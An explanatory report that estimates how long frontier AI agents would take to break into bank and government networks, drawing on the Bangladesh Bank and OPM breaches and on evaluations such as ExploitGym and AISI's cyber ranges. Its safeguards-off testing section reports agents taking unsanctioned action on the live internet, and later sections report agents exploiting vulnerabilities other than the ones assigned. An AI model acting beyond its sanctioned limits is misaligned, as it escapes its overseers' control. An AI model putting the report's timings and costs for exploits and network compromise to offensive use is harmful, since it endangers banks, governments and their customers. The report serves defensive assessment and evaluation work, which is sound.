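# How long a frontier AI system would need to break into bank and government computer systems, and what limits that timeline

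## What counts as breaking in, and which time is being measured?

A computer intrusion is an unauthorised entry into an organisation's systems, usually to steal, defraud or disrupt. Until recently, people did all the work of an intrusion. Some of it can now be done by an AI agent, which is an AI model connected to software that lets it run tools and take many steps towards a goal without a human choosing each one. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that frontier models, the most advanced available, reduce the expertise, time and resources that a sophisticated attack requires.

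How much time they save is harder to establish, because published figures start and stop at different points in a break-in. Crisanto and colleagues cite a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that criminal intruders in 2025 had an average "breakout time" of 29 minutes. This is the time from an intruder's entry to their reaching the next system in the same network. Robbing a bank could take longer, because the money may be many systems further on.

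### The stages of an intrusion

Analysts commonly describe intrusions with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. For a question about time, its 14 categories reduce to five stages.

The intruder begins with reconnaissance, gathering information about the target's staff, suppliers and internet-facing services. The next step is initial access, the first entry into the network. Sometimes the intruder gets in through a vulnerability, a weakness in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. This requires an exploit, a working method of using the weakness. The intruder can also get in by using stolen credentials or deceiving an employee. The first compromised account or machine seldom has the permissions needed for anything important, so the intruder must then gain higher ones. Lateral movement is the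 spread from the first compromised machine to others in the same network. Finally, the intruder carries out the objective, such as copying files, sending a payment or shutting down a service.

Intruders usually have to go through this sequence more than once. On each new machine, they have to look around again and often need new rights. If the organisation uses segmentation, which divides its network into zones and controls the traffic between them, they may have to repeat the cycle at each boundary. Several of MITRE's categories, such as keeping access and avoiding detection, continue throughout the operation and can add time at any point.

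There is more evidence of attackers using AI in some stages of a break-in than in others. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, classified 13,873 actions by 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In the breakdown that Crisanto and colleagues reproduce, initial access accounts for 7.42% of the actions and lateral movement for 0.7%. These percentages don't measure how long each stage lasted, and they cover only the misuse that Anthropic caught.

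### What banks and governments run

A bank's public website and mobile app have to accept traffic from anyone on the internet. Its office network connects staff laptops and carries email and documents. The core systems that keep the accounts, some of them decades old, sit behind these, along with the payment systems that exchange instructions with other banks. Many banks send those instructions through SWIFT, a messaging network for large transfers. Government bodies have a similar arrangement, but their core systems hold tax, benefit or personnel records instead of bank accounts.

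Any of these cases can involve outside suppliers, such as cloud companies that host systems, software makers that send updates, and contractors with their own log-ins. Crisanto and colleagues warn that when many firms rely on the same few providers, trouble at one provider can spread across those firms.

Governments also keep their most sensitive material on classified networks that have no ordinary connection to the internet. Controlling a ministry's office network does not by itself give an attacker a way into these, so the time measured for an office network is very little guide to how long a classified one would take to break into.

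### Four end points

News reports use "hacked" for at least four outcomes. The smallest is one compromised machine, perhaps a laptop in a branch office. A much larger one is control of the office network, with administrator rights that let the intruder read mail, open files and sign in as almost anyone. The third is access to the systems that hold money or records, which may require getting into a separate zone that ordinary staff accounts cannot enter. The fourth is the harm itself, when money or data is stolen or a service stops.

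The intruder's purpose determines which of these is relevant. A spy who wants a ministry's correspondence may need access only to its office network, while a thief who controls a bank's office network would still need to reach the systems that move money.

The time between access and harm also varies. Anyone who can read a personnel agency's records can usually copy them, so harm may follow soon after access. Stealing money may take longer, because a fraudulent payment has to pass through other banks, with their own checks and opening hours, before anyone can spend the money.

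### Four measures of time

Clock time is the hours or days that pass while the agent works. Expert time is how long a skilled human would need for the same task, which researchers use to measure its difficulty. A third measure is the time between the disclosure of a vulnerability and its first use by attackers. This matters because disclosure usually starts a race to install the patch, the software update that removes the vulnerability. The fourth is the time from an intruder's initial access until somebody notices.

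In a hypothetical attack on a bank, a software maker discloses a vulnerability and publishes a patch on 1 March. On 4 March, before the bank has installed the patch, an AI agent uses the vulnerability to get in, and six hours later it controls the office network. A skilled human would have needed 20 hours for the same work. The bank's security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches its systems for signs of attack and responds to them, notices the intrusion on 24 March. It would be correct to say that the attack took six hours of clock time, 20 hours of expert time, three days from disclosure to entry, or 20 days from entry to detection. If the agent also moves money on 18 March, the clock time to that point is two weeks, but the disclosure and detection times don't change.

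Expert time, meaning how long a human specialist needs for a task, is the measure most easily mistaken for a forecast of how long an AI would take. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models, timed specialists on just over a third of the tasks behind its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and used experts' estimates for the rest. It uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in minutes. UK AISI also cautions that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

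The disclosure interval applies to fewer break-ins than its prominence suggests. It has no meaning for a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, because the attack comes before any disclosure or patch. It also doesn't apply when the intruder signs in with valid credentials. Crisanto and colleagues, citing the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of breaches, attribute 31% of initial access to exploited vulnerabilities and 13% to abused credentials. Exploitation is the most common way in, but most breaches start another way.

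### Two intrusions by people

Two well-documented cases from before AI agents give a baseline. In 2016 thieves stole $81 million from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. The US Department of Justice has published an FBI investigator's affidavit that gives dates for the stages of the attack. The intruders, whom the FBI links to North Korea, were researching Bangladeshi banks online by 7 October 2014. On 29 January 2015 they emailed 16 addresses at the central bank, posing as a job applicant, and by 24 February at least three of the bank's computers had tried to download the file linked in the emails. In March the intruders were moving within the network and had installed a backdoor. They reached the system that handled the bank's SWIFT messages on 29 January 2016, exactly a year after the first emails.

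*The Lazarus heist*, White and Lee's account for the BBC, describes the theft itself. At 20:36 on Thursday 4 February, when it was morning in New York, the intruders began sending 35 transfer requests worth $951 million to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept its dollars. The Bangladeshi weekend began the next day, New York's weekend followed, and Monday was a holiday in the Philippines, where most of the money was due to go. That gave the thieves five clear days. Most of the money still stayed where it was, because a word in the receiving branch's address matched the name of a sanctioned ship and set off the Federal Reserve's automatic checks. Five transfers worth $101 million got through, but a bank employee who spotted a misspelt name stopped $20 million of that.

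The intruders may have spent little of the preceding year on computer work. White and Lee think they used it to arrange routes for the money. Accomplices opened four accounts in Manila in May 2015 and left them untouched for months. The FBI investigator also found that one attempt to log in to the payment system used the name of a South American currency exchange, another target of the same group, which he took as a probable slip by people running several intrusions at once. An AI agent that did the technical steps faster would not have shortened the time spent opening accounts or waiting for the right weekend. The affidavit does not show how much of the gap between March 2015 and January 2016 was waiting and how much was slow progress towards the payment system.

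The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, was breached more quickly. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), an intruder gained a foothold on 7 May 2014 with a contractor's credentials, probably reached the agency's mainframe in June, and copied background-investigation files in July and August. The intruder took personnel records in December and fingerprint data around 26 March 2015. OPM was already watching a different intruder, which it expelled in late May for getting too close to the security-clearance files, according to SecurityWeek. At that point OPM did not know about the newer foothold, which was 20 days old.

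The table counts days from the first emails sent to Bangladesh Bank and, for OPM, from the 7 May foothold. Neither record includes the date when the attackers gained control of the office network, so the table uses the first sign of movement inside it instead.

| Point reached | Bangladesh Bank | OPM |
|---|---|---|
| One compromised machine | within about 26 days | day 0 |
| Movement inside the network | 31 to 61 days | 25 to 54 days |
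| System holding money or records | 365 days | 25 to 54 days (probable) |
| Money moved or data stolen | 371 days | 55 to 116 days |
| Discovery | about 373 days | about 343 days |

The starting dates are as open to dispute as the end points. Before May 2014 someone had taken documents describing OPM's systems, and a witness told the House Oversight Committee that these would have helped an attacker understand how the systems fitted together. The Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) describes the 2014 and 2015 breaches as "likely connected and possibly coordinated". The timeline places the first evidence of activity tied to the stolen personnel and background data in December 2013. Counting from then would add about five months to every OPM figure in the table. The earliest known access of any kind dates from July 2012.

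Investigators also tend to revise their estimates of how long intruders went undetected. Five weeks after the Bangladesh theft, Fortune (2016) reported that investigators suspected the intruders had watched the bank's systems "probably for weeks"; the true figure was about a year. OPM's logs were so poor that the Committee's staff thought the country would never know for certain everything the intruders took (Nextgov, *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012*, 2016).

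Both organisations were poorly defended. ISACA's *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist* describes four unmonitored computers and four unmonitored servers linked to SWIFT, the domestic settlement system and the open internet. An investigator quoted in Fortune's *How Hackers May Have Pulled Off the $81 Million Bangladesh Central Bank* (2016) said that the bank had no firewall and used second-hand $10 network switches. The Committee called the OPM breach preventable. The elapsed times therefore reflect patient attackers working inside weakly defended networks, and a better-run bank could have delayed the same attackers for longer or caught them sooner.

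### What the tests measure

Nobody can lawfully test an AI agent on a working bank without the bank's consent, so most of the evidence on AI comes from exercises. A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained exercise in which the solver must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Each task tests one skill, and solving it corresponds to at most one step of an intrusion. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that CTFs may be approaching saturation, the point at which models solve so many that scores no longer distinguish one model from another.

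A cyber range is a simulated network used to test multi-step attacks. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, ending in full takeover. UK AISI estimates that the attack takes 20 hours of expert time, and Crisanto and colleagues estimate 14 to 20. Frontier models have completed it, but the agent starts with access to the network, so the exercise doesn't test initial access. The range also has no active defenders, and the agent is not penalised for actions that would set off alerts. Of the four end points, completing the range is closest to control of the office network, in a small organisation with nobody monitoring it.

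Testers also fix a token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, which limits its effort and cost. UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons and up to 100 million on its ranges. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the testers raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, too little to deter someone trying to rob a bank. UK AISI charts progress on "The Last Ones" against tokens spent rather than time, and converting tokens to hours requires knowing how fast the model runs and how long its tools take to respond.

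Testers also run some tests with safeguards off. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and access rules a developer uses to limit harmful use of a model, and testers remove some of them to find out what the model can do without them. This carries its own risks. Willison (2026) quotes a UK AISI report on 122 such attempts in July 2026, in which the testers found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, without success. Results from these tests overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the same model through the developer's service. They are closer to what someone could do with an open-weight model, one whose parameters are published, because that person can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot restore them.

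## How fast can AI find a software flaw and turn it into an attack?

AI models became good at finding vulnerabilities well before they became good at exploiting them. In the month before it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic described its earlier model Opus 4.6 as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". Opus 4.6 had found a set of vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code, but it produced a working exploit from them only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced a working exploit 181 times.

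### Why an exploit is harder than a crash

Many serious vulnerabilities are mistakes in how a program handles memory. To show that such a mistake is real, a researcher only needs an input that crashes the program. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a crash proves an input can reach the vulnerability but doesn't prove that an attacker could do harm with it.

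An exploit has to make the program do something the attacker has chosen, such as opening a restricted file. Whether it works depends on how the program has arranged its memory at that moment, which the attacker can't predict from the source code alone. Modern systems also vary this arrangement and isolate parts of the program, so an attacker often has to combine several steps, any of which can fail.

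Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built a test called ExploitBench to measure how far a model gets in turning a flaw into an attack. It uses 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and divides the work into 16 abilities grouped in five tiers. Cheng and colleagues report that every model could trigger the vulnerabilities, but models older than Opus 4.6 made almost no further progress. Mythos Preview reached the top tier, where the attacker can run any code in the engine, on 21 of the 41. Only one other model on the scoreboard reached that tier, on two vulnerabilities and with the help of proprietary software.

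The gap between the two abilities has since narrowed but not closed. *CyberGym* (2025) tests agents on 1,507 real vulnerabilities. For each one, the agent gets a description and the source code, and has to produce an input that triggers the vulnerability. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built for security work, scored 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. The same model scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a related collection that requires a full exploit.

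### UK AISI's capture-the-flag results

Capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges test whether a model can both find a flaw and exploit it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its CTFs in four levels of difficulty. No model completed a task at the highest level, expert, before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, averaged over five runs with a budget of up to 50 million tokens.

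A later AISI comparison gave Mythos Preview 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 71.4%. Chance is a likelier reason for the lower Mythos score than a change of model version, because each score is based on few runs. AISI did receive a newer version of Mythos after its first test, but that probably doesn't explain the lower score, because the newer version was stronger. It completed the simulated network attack "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, compared with three for its predecessor. GPT-5.5's lead of less than three points is also too small to show that it is the better model.

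These scores are success rates and don't measure speed. They also come from exercises designed to have a solution, so the agent knows from the start that there is a weakness a person could exploit, which an intruder looking at ordinary software can't assume.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can exploit 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It then has two hours to get unauthorized code running on the target, and proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text.

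The table gives the results for four of the seven models. For the main test, Wang and colleagues switched off the standard protections that operating systems and browsers use against exploits. They then repeated the successful tasks with the protections on.

| Model | Exploits, out of 898 | Average time per successful attempt | Exploits with standard protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 55 minutes | 45 |
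| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 50 minutes | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 51 minutes | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 18 minutes | 0 |

The right-hand column is the better guide to a real computer, and there even the strongest model succeeded on 5% of the collection. The times leave out every failed attempt. Dividing the total time the agents spent by the number of exploits gives about ten hours of agent time per exploit for Mythos Preview and nine for GPT-5.5. Calculated the same way, GPT-5.5's cost is about $260 per exploit, compared with $23 for the average successful attempt. An attacker can run many attempts in parallel, so ten hours of agent time might pass in much less clock time. These averages are less useful to an attacker who needs to exploit one particular vulnerability, because most attempts produced nothing.

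In other respects the test understates what the models could do. Each had one attempt per task, and some of the 898 vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit. The two-hour limit also reduced the number of exploits Mythos Preview produced. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after the two-hour mark, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

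The scoring was also strict. Mythos Preview retrieved the hidden text in 226 tasks, but Wang and colleagues didn't count 69 of them because it had used a different vulnerability from the one assigned, usually a more useful one nearby. The substitute would work just as well for an intruder, and these cases show that the agent could find vulnerabilities as well as exploit the ones it was given.

The researchers got all of these results with safeguards off. When they switched OpenAI's ordinary filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it used any tools.

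Newer models score higher on ExploitGym than Mythos Preview, whose 157 exploits amount to 17%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its current flagship model, reports 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, in a version with fewer safeguards, scores 30.4%. But OpenAI ran its two models with no time limit, which could account for part of the difference.

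A more serious concern about scores on old vulnerabilities is that a model may have seen the patches, and sometimes the exploits, in training, because they have been public for months or years. OpenAI therefore built a second version of ExploitBench from 20 V8 vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra's score fell from 100% on the original to 39.0% on the new version. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% when OpenAI loosened a limit on the number of steps. Memory of old exploits isn't the only possible cause, since some of the 20 may not be exploitable under the test's rules. Still, a bank that keeps up with its patches is exposed mainly to recent vulnerabilities, so the lower scores are more relevant to it.

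### How many vulnerabilities has Mythos Preview found?

The largest numbers in this field are for finding flaws, not for turning them into attacks. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to check important software. Anthropic said in a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that these partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 400 of them.

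Outsiders cannot check that total because most of the partners' findings were still private. By convention, whoever finds a vulnerability keeps the details private for up to 90 days while the software's maker prepares a patch. The count therefore depends on the partners' judgement of which findings are real and which are serious, and on Anthropic's account of that judgement.

Better evidence comes from a separate scan that Anthropic ran on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By the time of the update, 1,752 of those 6,202 had been reviewed, mostly by six independent security firms and in a small number of cases by Anthropic itself. The reviewers found that 1,587 (about nine in ten) were real and that 1,094 (just over six in ten) deserved the high or critical rating. Anthropic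 projects that the scan will yield nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities, assuming the remaining findings are confirmed at the same rate.

The review is evidence that Mythos Preview finds real vulnerabilities in large numbers, but it doesn't confirm any of the partners' 10,000 or show how many of the vulnerabilities an attacker could use. Anthropic describes one case in which the model went on to build an exploit, for a vulnerability in wolfSSL, a security library that runs on billions of devices. The exploit would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked legitimate to visitors. Such an attack would deceive a bank's customers but wouldn't give anyone access to the bank's network. The library's developers have since patched the vulnerability.

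### Hours and dollars per exploit

Few of these results include how long the work took. The most detailed timings come from *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic researchers studied how quickly a model can work backwards from a patch to the vulnerability it fixes. They gave the agent the patch and the software from before and after it, which is roughly what an attacker would have on the day of release.

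Given 18 Firefox patches, Mythos Preview caused its first crash in about 12 minutes and had its first working exploit in just under an hour. It exploited eight of the 18 in roughly 12 hours. Given 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code Microsoft does not publish, it caused its first crash in 31 minutes. It produced eight exploits, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. These eight cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

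These timings are favourable. For each Firefox vulnerability, Xiao and colleagues added the time of the fastest of three attempts to cause a crash to the time of the fastest of three attempts to build the exploit. A single attempt would usually have taken longer. The exploits also ran against Firefox's code engine by itself, so an attack on a user's browser would have had to get through further protections. For Windows, the timings leave out about two hours of preparatory processing. Even with several hours added, the work would take a day or so, compared with the weeks of an expert's time that Xiao and colleagues say has been the usual assumption.

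OpenAI has since tested the whole process on a much larger scale, starting without any known vulnerability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes a run in mid-October 2026 on the latest version of the Linux kernel. One group of agents selected the 7% of the code most worth examining, and another found 2,308 possible vulnerabilities in it within 12 hours. Further agents reproduced 1,724 of these in 30 hours. The run produced working exploits for 948 distinct vulnerabilities, at an average cost of $1,279.

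The scan and the human analysis took ten days. Because many agents worked at once, the run shows how much a well-funded team can produce in that time rather than how long one exploit takes. A smaller run is closer to what an attacker would face at a careful organisation. Against a version of Linux with extra protections and fewer exposed parts, the same system produced 21 exploits in 112 hours for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. Hardening therefore cut the number of exploits far more than it raised the price of each one.

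People still had to check the results. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but reviewers found that 20 of them used a different zero-day from the one assigned. As with ExploitGym, this is a problem for a researcher cataloguing vulnerabilities but much less of one for an intruder.

All 948 exploits require an account on the machine, so they would help someone who already has initial access gain higher rights. Exploits that provide initial access are more valuable, and there is less evidence on how long they take to develop. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports that an unreleased model built five attacks on browsers and operating systems over a few months. One could remotely run code on a Linux machine without any action by its user. Those months cover the whole project, so they give only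 a loose upper limit on the time needed for any one attack.

### From public software to a bank

Recent tests have made it a much weaker objection that these results may not carry over to a bank because the agent often starts with the vulnerability in hand. In the Linux run, the agent started with only the code. Irregular, a company that tests AI models and worked with OpenAI on this evaluation, set 226 tasks on current software and devices without planting any weakness. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included a zero-day in a widely used database system, which would let anyone able to connect to the server run commands on it. Neither model solved a task in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In another test, 19 models attacked 300 servers with no prior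 knowledge of each target, and the best success rate was 69.3%, according to Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026). Researchers had set up those servers for the test, so the same rate shouldn't be expected against working organisations.

The agents also usually had the source code. The Windows results show that they can work without it, and OpenAI reports that Astra worked out the core logic of 88% of programs in a test that withheld the source. In all of these cases, the agents had a copy of the program that they could take apart and crash as often as they liked. In ExploitGym, they could also reset the target after a mistake.

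An outsider has no such copy of the software a bank has written for itself, like the system behind its online accounts. That software runs on the bank's own machines, so an outsider can study it only by sending it requests and looking at the replies. This is slower, and the bank's SOC could notice any failed attempt. (A mobile banking app is an exception, because anyone can download it.) None of the clock times above applies here. There is some evidence that such software has vulnerabilities a model could find. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that British government departments found more than 400 using frontier models. But the departments had permission to look, which an intruder would not have.

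But a bank also runs software that many other organizations use. Its staff use ordinary browsers and operating systems, and many of its servers run common databases and Linux kernels. Laboratory results transfer much better to this software. An attacker can buy or download the same product, spend a day or a week building the exploit on their own computers, and approach the bank only when it works. The bank cannot detect this preparation. The time spent on the exploit also does not add to the time the intruder spends inside the network, which may be very short if the exploit was ready beforehand.

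An exploit is usually only one step in an attack, but with some systems it is enough to steal the money. Smart contracts, for example, are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency according to public code. Cheng and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 12 smart contracts that thieves had already robbed in 2026, and in simulation it exploited all 12 and took $35 million. At a bank, the intruder would still have to cross the network. Two OpenAI models took a median of 15.4 and 42.6 hours to cross a hardened simulated network with no human defenders, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

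## How long do AI agents take to compromise a simulated network?

A cyber range tests whether an AI agent can combine the skills that CTFs test one at a time. The agent has to find the machines on the network, take over one of them, use what it learns there to reach the next, and continue until it controls its target. According to AISI, real attacks link dozens of steps like these and take human experts many hours, days or weeks.

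An agent that is good at every step of an attack can still fail to complete the whole sequence. If it had a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps and could never retry, it would complete all 32 only 19% of the time. In practice agents do retry, so a weakness at one step can add hours even to a successful attack.

Irregular reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, choose between branches or recover from their own mistakes. Its *CyScenarioBench* addresses this problem by testing models on whole attack scenarios. Scores on single tasks can hide large differences between models. When Irregular tested OpenAI's models on individual network-attack tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, Astra succeeded in every run it completed and Sol never succeeded.

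### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The network in The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four sections, according to AISI. Its designers arranged the vulnerabilities in a 32-step chain that would take an expert about 20 hours to complete, so a route to full control certainly exists.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. AISI found that it completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, never finished and averaged 16 steps. Most of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from the three attempts it finished.

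Any clock time to full control of The Last Ones would cover only the minority of attempts that succeeded, because the agent never gained full control in the others. A company would still have a serious problem if an intruder got 18 steps into its network, even without full control.

AISI recorded six successes in ten attempts with the newer version of Mythos Preview and three in ten with GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, since three successes are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The improvement from three to six could be luck on its own, but the newer version also finished a range that the earlier version had failed to finish.

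That range was Cooling Tower, which includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places such as factories and power stations. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in the section made up of ordinary office technology, so its failure was little evidence about how well it could attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

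Cooling Tower is more relevant to a government body that runs water or power systems than to a bank. But as in a bank's network, an intruder has to get through ordinary office systems before reaching the specialised ones. AISI describes the networks in both ranges as small and undefended, and it needed a harder target once models could finish both.

### Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results from that harder target, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design.

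The company has three separate Windows networks, for corporate, management and research use. According to Help Net Security, staff use single sign-on, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and the machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them. The machines also run protective software that can respond to an attack automatically. These networks are much better defended than the one the thieves found at Bangladesh Bank in 2015.

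Zero Energy also has no deliberately planted route to the target, unlike The Last Ones. The NCSC's reviewers did not find a complete route, according to a summary cited in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Unlike in a CTF, an agent could therefore have used its whole budget looking for a route that did not exist.

Each agent started on an attacker's machine with a connection to the network but no username or password. Its only instruction was to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in the research network. Help Net Security reports that the agents formed hypotheses about how the defended services worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any earlier range.

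The people who built the range had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

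| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median clock time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | no successful run | no successful run |

According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Even 12 successes out of 12 do not prove that a model will always succeed, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20. But these results are much stronger evidence of reliability than three or six successes out of ten.

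They are also better evidence about time than ExploitGym's averages, which excluded failed attempts, because every attempt here succeeded.

### Five hours or fifteen?

The median of 15.4 hours is a better estimate of how long a single attack on this network would take than the five hours given in several headlines. The five-hour figure comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget. The fastest run still matters to defenders because a response that takes ten hours would be in time to stop the median run but too late to stop the fastest.

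An attacker might hope to get the shorter time by launching 12 agents at once and waiting for the first to finish. AISI's tests show that parallel runs are practical, because some of its 12 runs must have overlapped. Diario TI reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and 12 runs with a median of 15.4 hours would not fit into four days one after another.

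But a tester can give every agent its own copy of the network, while an attacker has only one real target. Agents attacking the same network might help each other, or they might interfere with each other's work and set off more alerts. The Zero Energy results do not show whether 12 agents on one network would finish in five hours, in 15, or not at all.

Zero Energy also provides a rough way to convert the token budget of The Last Ones into hours. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, or about 4.7 million an hour. At that rate, using the full budget of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones would take about 21 hours. Mythos Preview may run at a different speed, and a successful attempt may not need the whole budget. But if the estimate is roughly right, the agent was not much faster than the expert's 20 hours. It would finish sooner mainly because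 it could work through the night, while a person would probably spread those 20 hours over two or three working days.

### How the test conditions affect these times

The condition that most clearly affected the times was an error in the setup of the range's router, which let the agents reach protected internal servers from their starting machine. AISI had intended them to compromise the company's outward-facing machines first. The agents therefore skipped work that an outsider would have to do, so the published times understate how long a complete break-in would take, by an unknown amount. In a passage quoted by Mathur, AISI describes the agents' position as one of "assumed compromise". It plans to test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

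The error matters much less for an intruder who is already inside. Some would even start with an advantage the agents lacked. The OPM intruder, for example, had a contractor's credentials, while the agents on Zero Energy had none. An earlier break-in can also shorten a later one. RAND observed an AI model saving time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on a target.

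Two other conditions made the network easier to attack than a fully maintained one. AISI switched off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored passwords, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. The systems also lacked every patch released since the start of September, so they were at least ten weeks behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. A company with those protections and patches in place might have held out longer or stopped the agents completely. That possibility is worth taking seriously because no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded in Irregular's tests. The missing patches matter less if the result is used to judge an organisation that is equally far behind.

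The network's protective software ran automatically, but there was no security operations centre (SOC), and no person or AI system responded to alerts. This favours the attacker, especially a slow one. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted nearly two days, during which a real SOC would have had many chances to notice it. An agent trying to stay hidden might also have to work more slowly. The newer generation may have improved little at evasion, since Irregular measured 52% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that test it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh also cautions that the result is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

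AISI also ran the models with their safeguards off, so the results overstate what an attacker could do through OpenAI's public service. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests, which tried to make it give forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in 12, but an attacker would need it to keep cooperating for many hours while OpenAI monitored the account.

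Other conditions held the agents back. They had no internet connection to look up technical documents or published research, and no person to redirect them when they were pursuing a bad idea. AISI also says that a larger budget or better software around the model could improve the results. For these reasons, it calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in the post that The Jakarta Post quotes. That floor applies to what the models can do under the test's conditions. A real company's network might take longer to compromise, because it might have a SOC, newer patches and a properly configured router.

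The effect of the simplified network is harder to judge. Zero Energy has no cloud services, although most organisations now rely on them to manage who can sign in. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that a network run entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today. An agent attacking a cloud-based organisation would face different systems, and the test doesn't show whether those would take more or less time to compromise.

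The simulated network had no real users or old equipment, which probably made the agents' work harder. In a real organisation, an intruder can exploit staff who reuse passwords or fall for deceptive emails, and old systems that organisations often keep running because something important depends on them. However, a large organisation has many more machines to search, and an employee may report something odd. Taking these differences together, Haigh suggested that the simulated network might be more secure than many working ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

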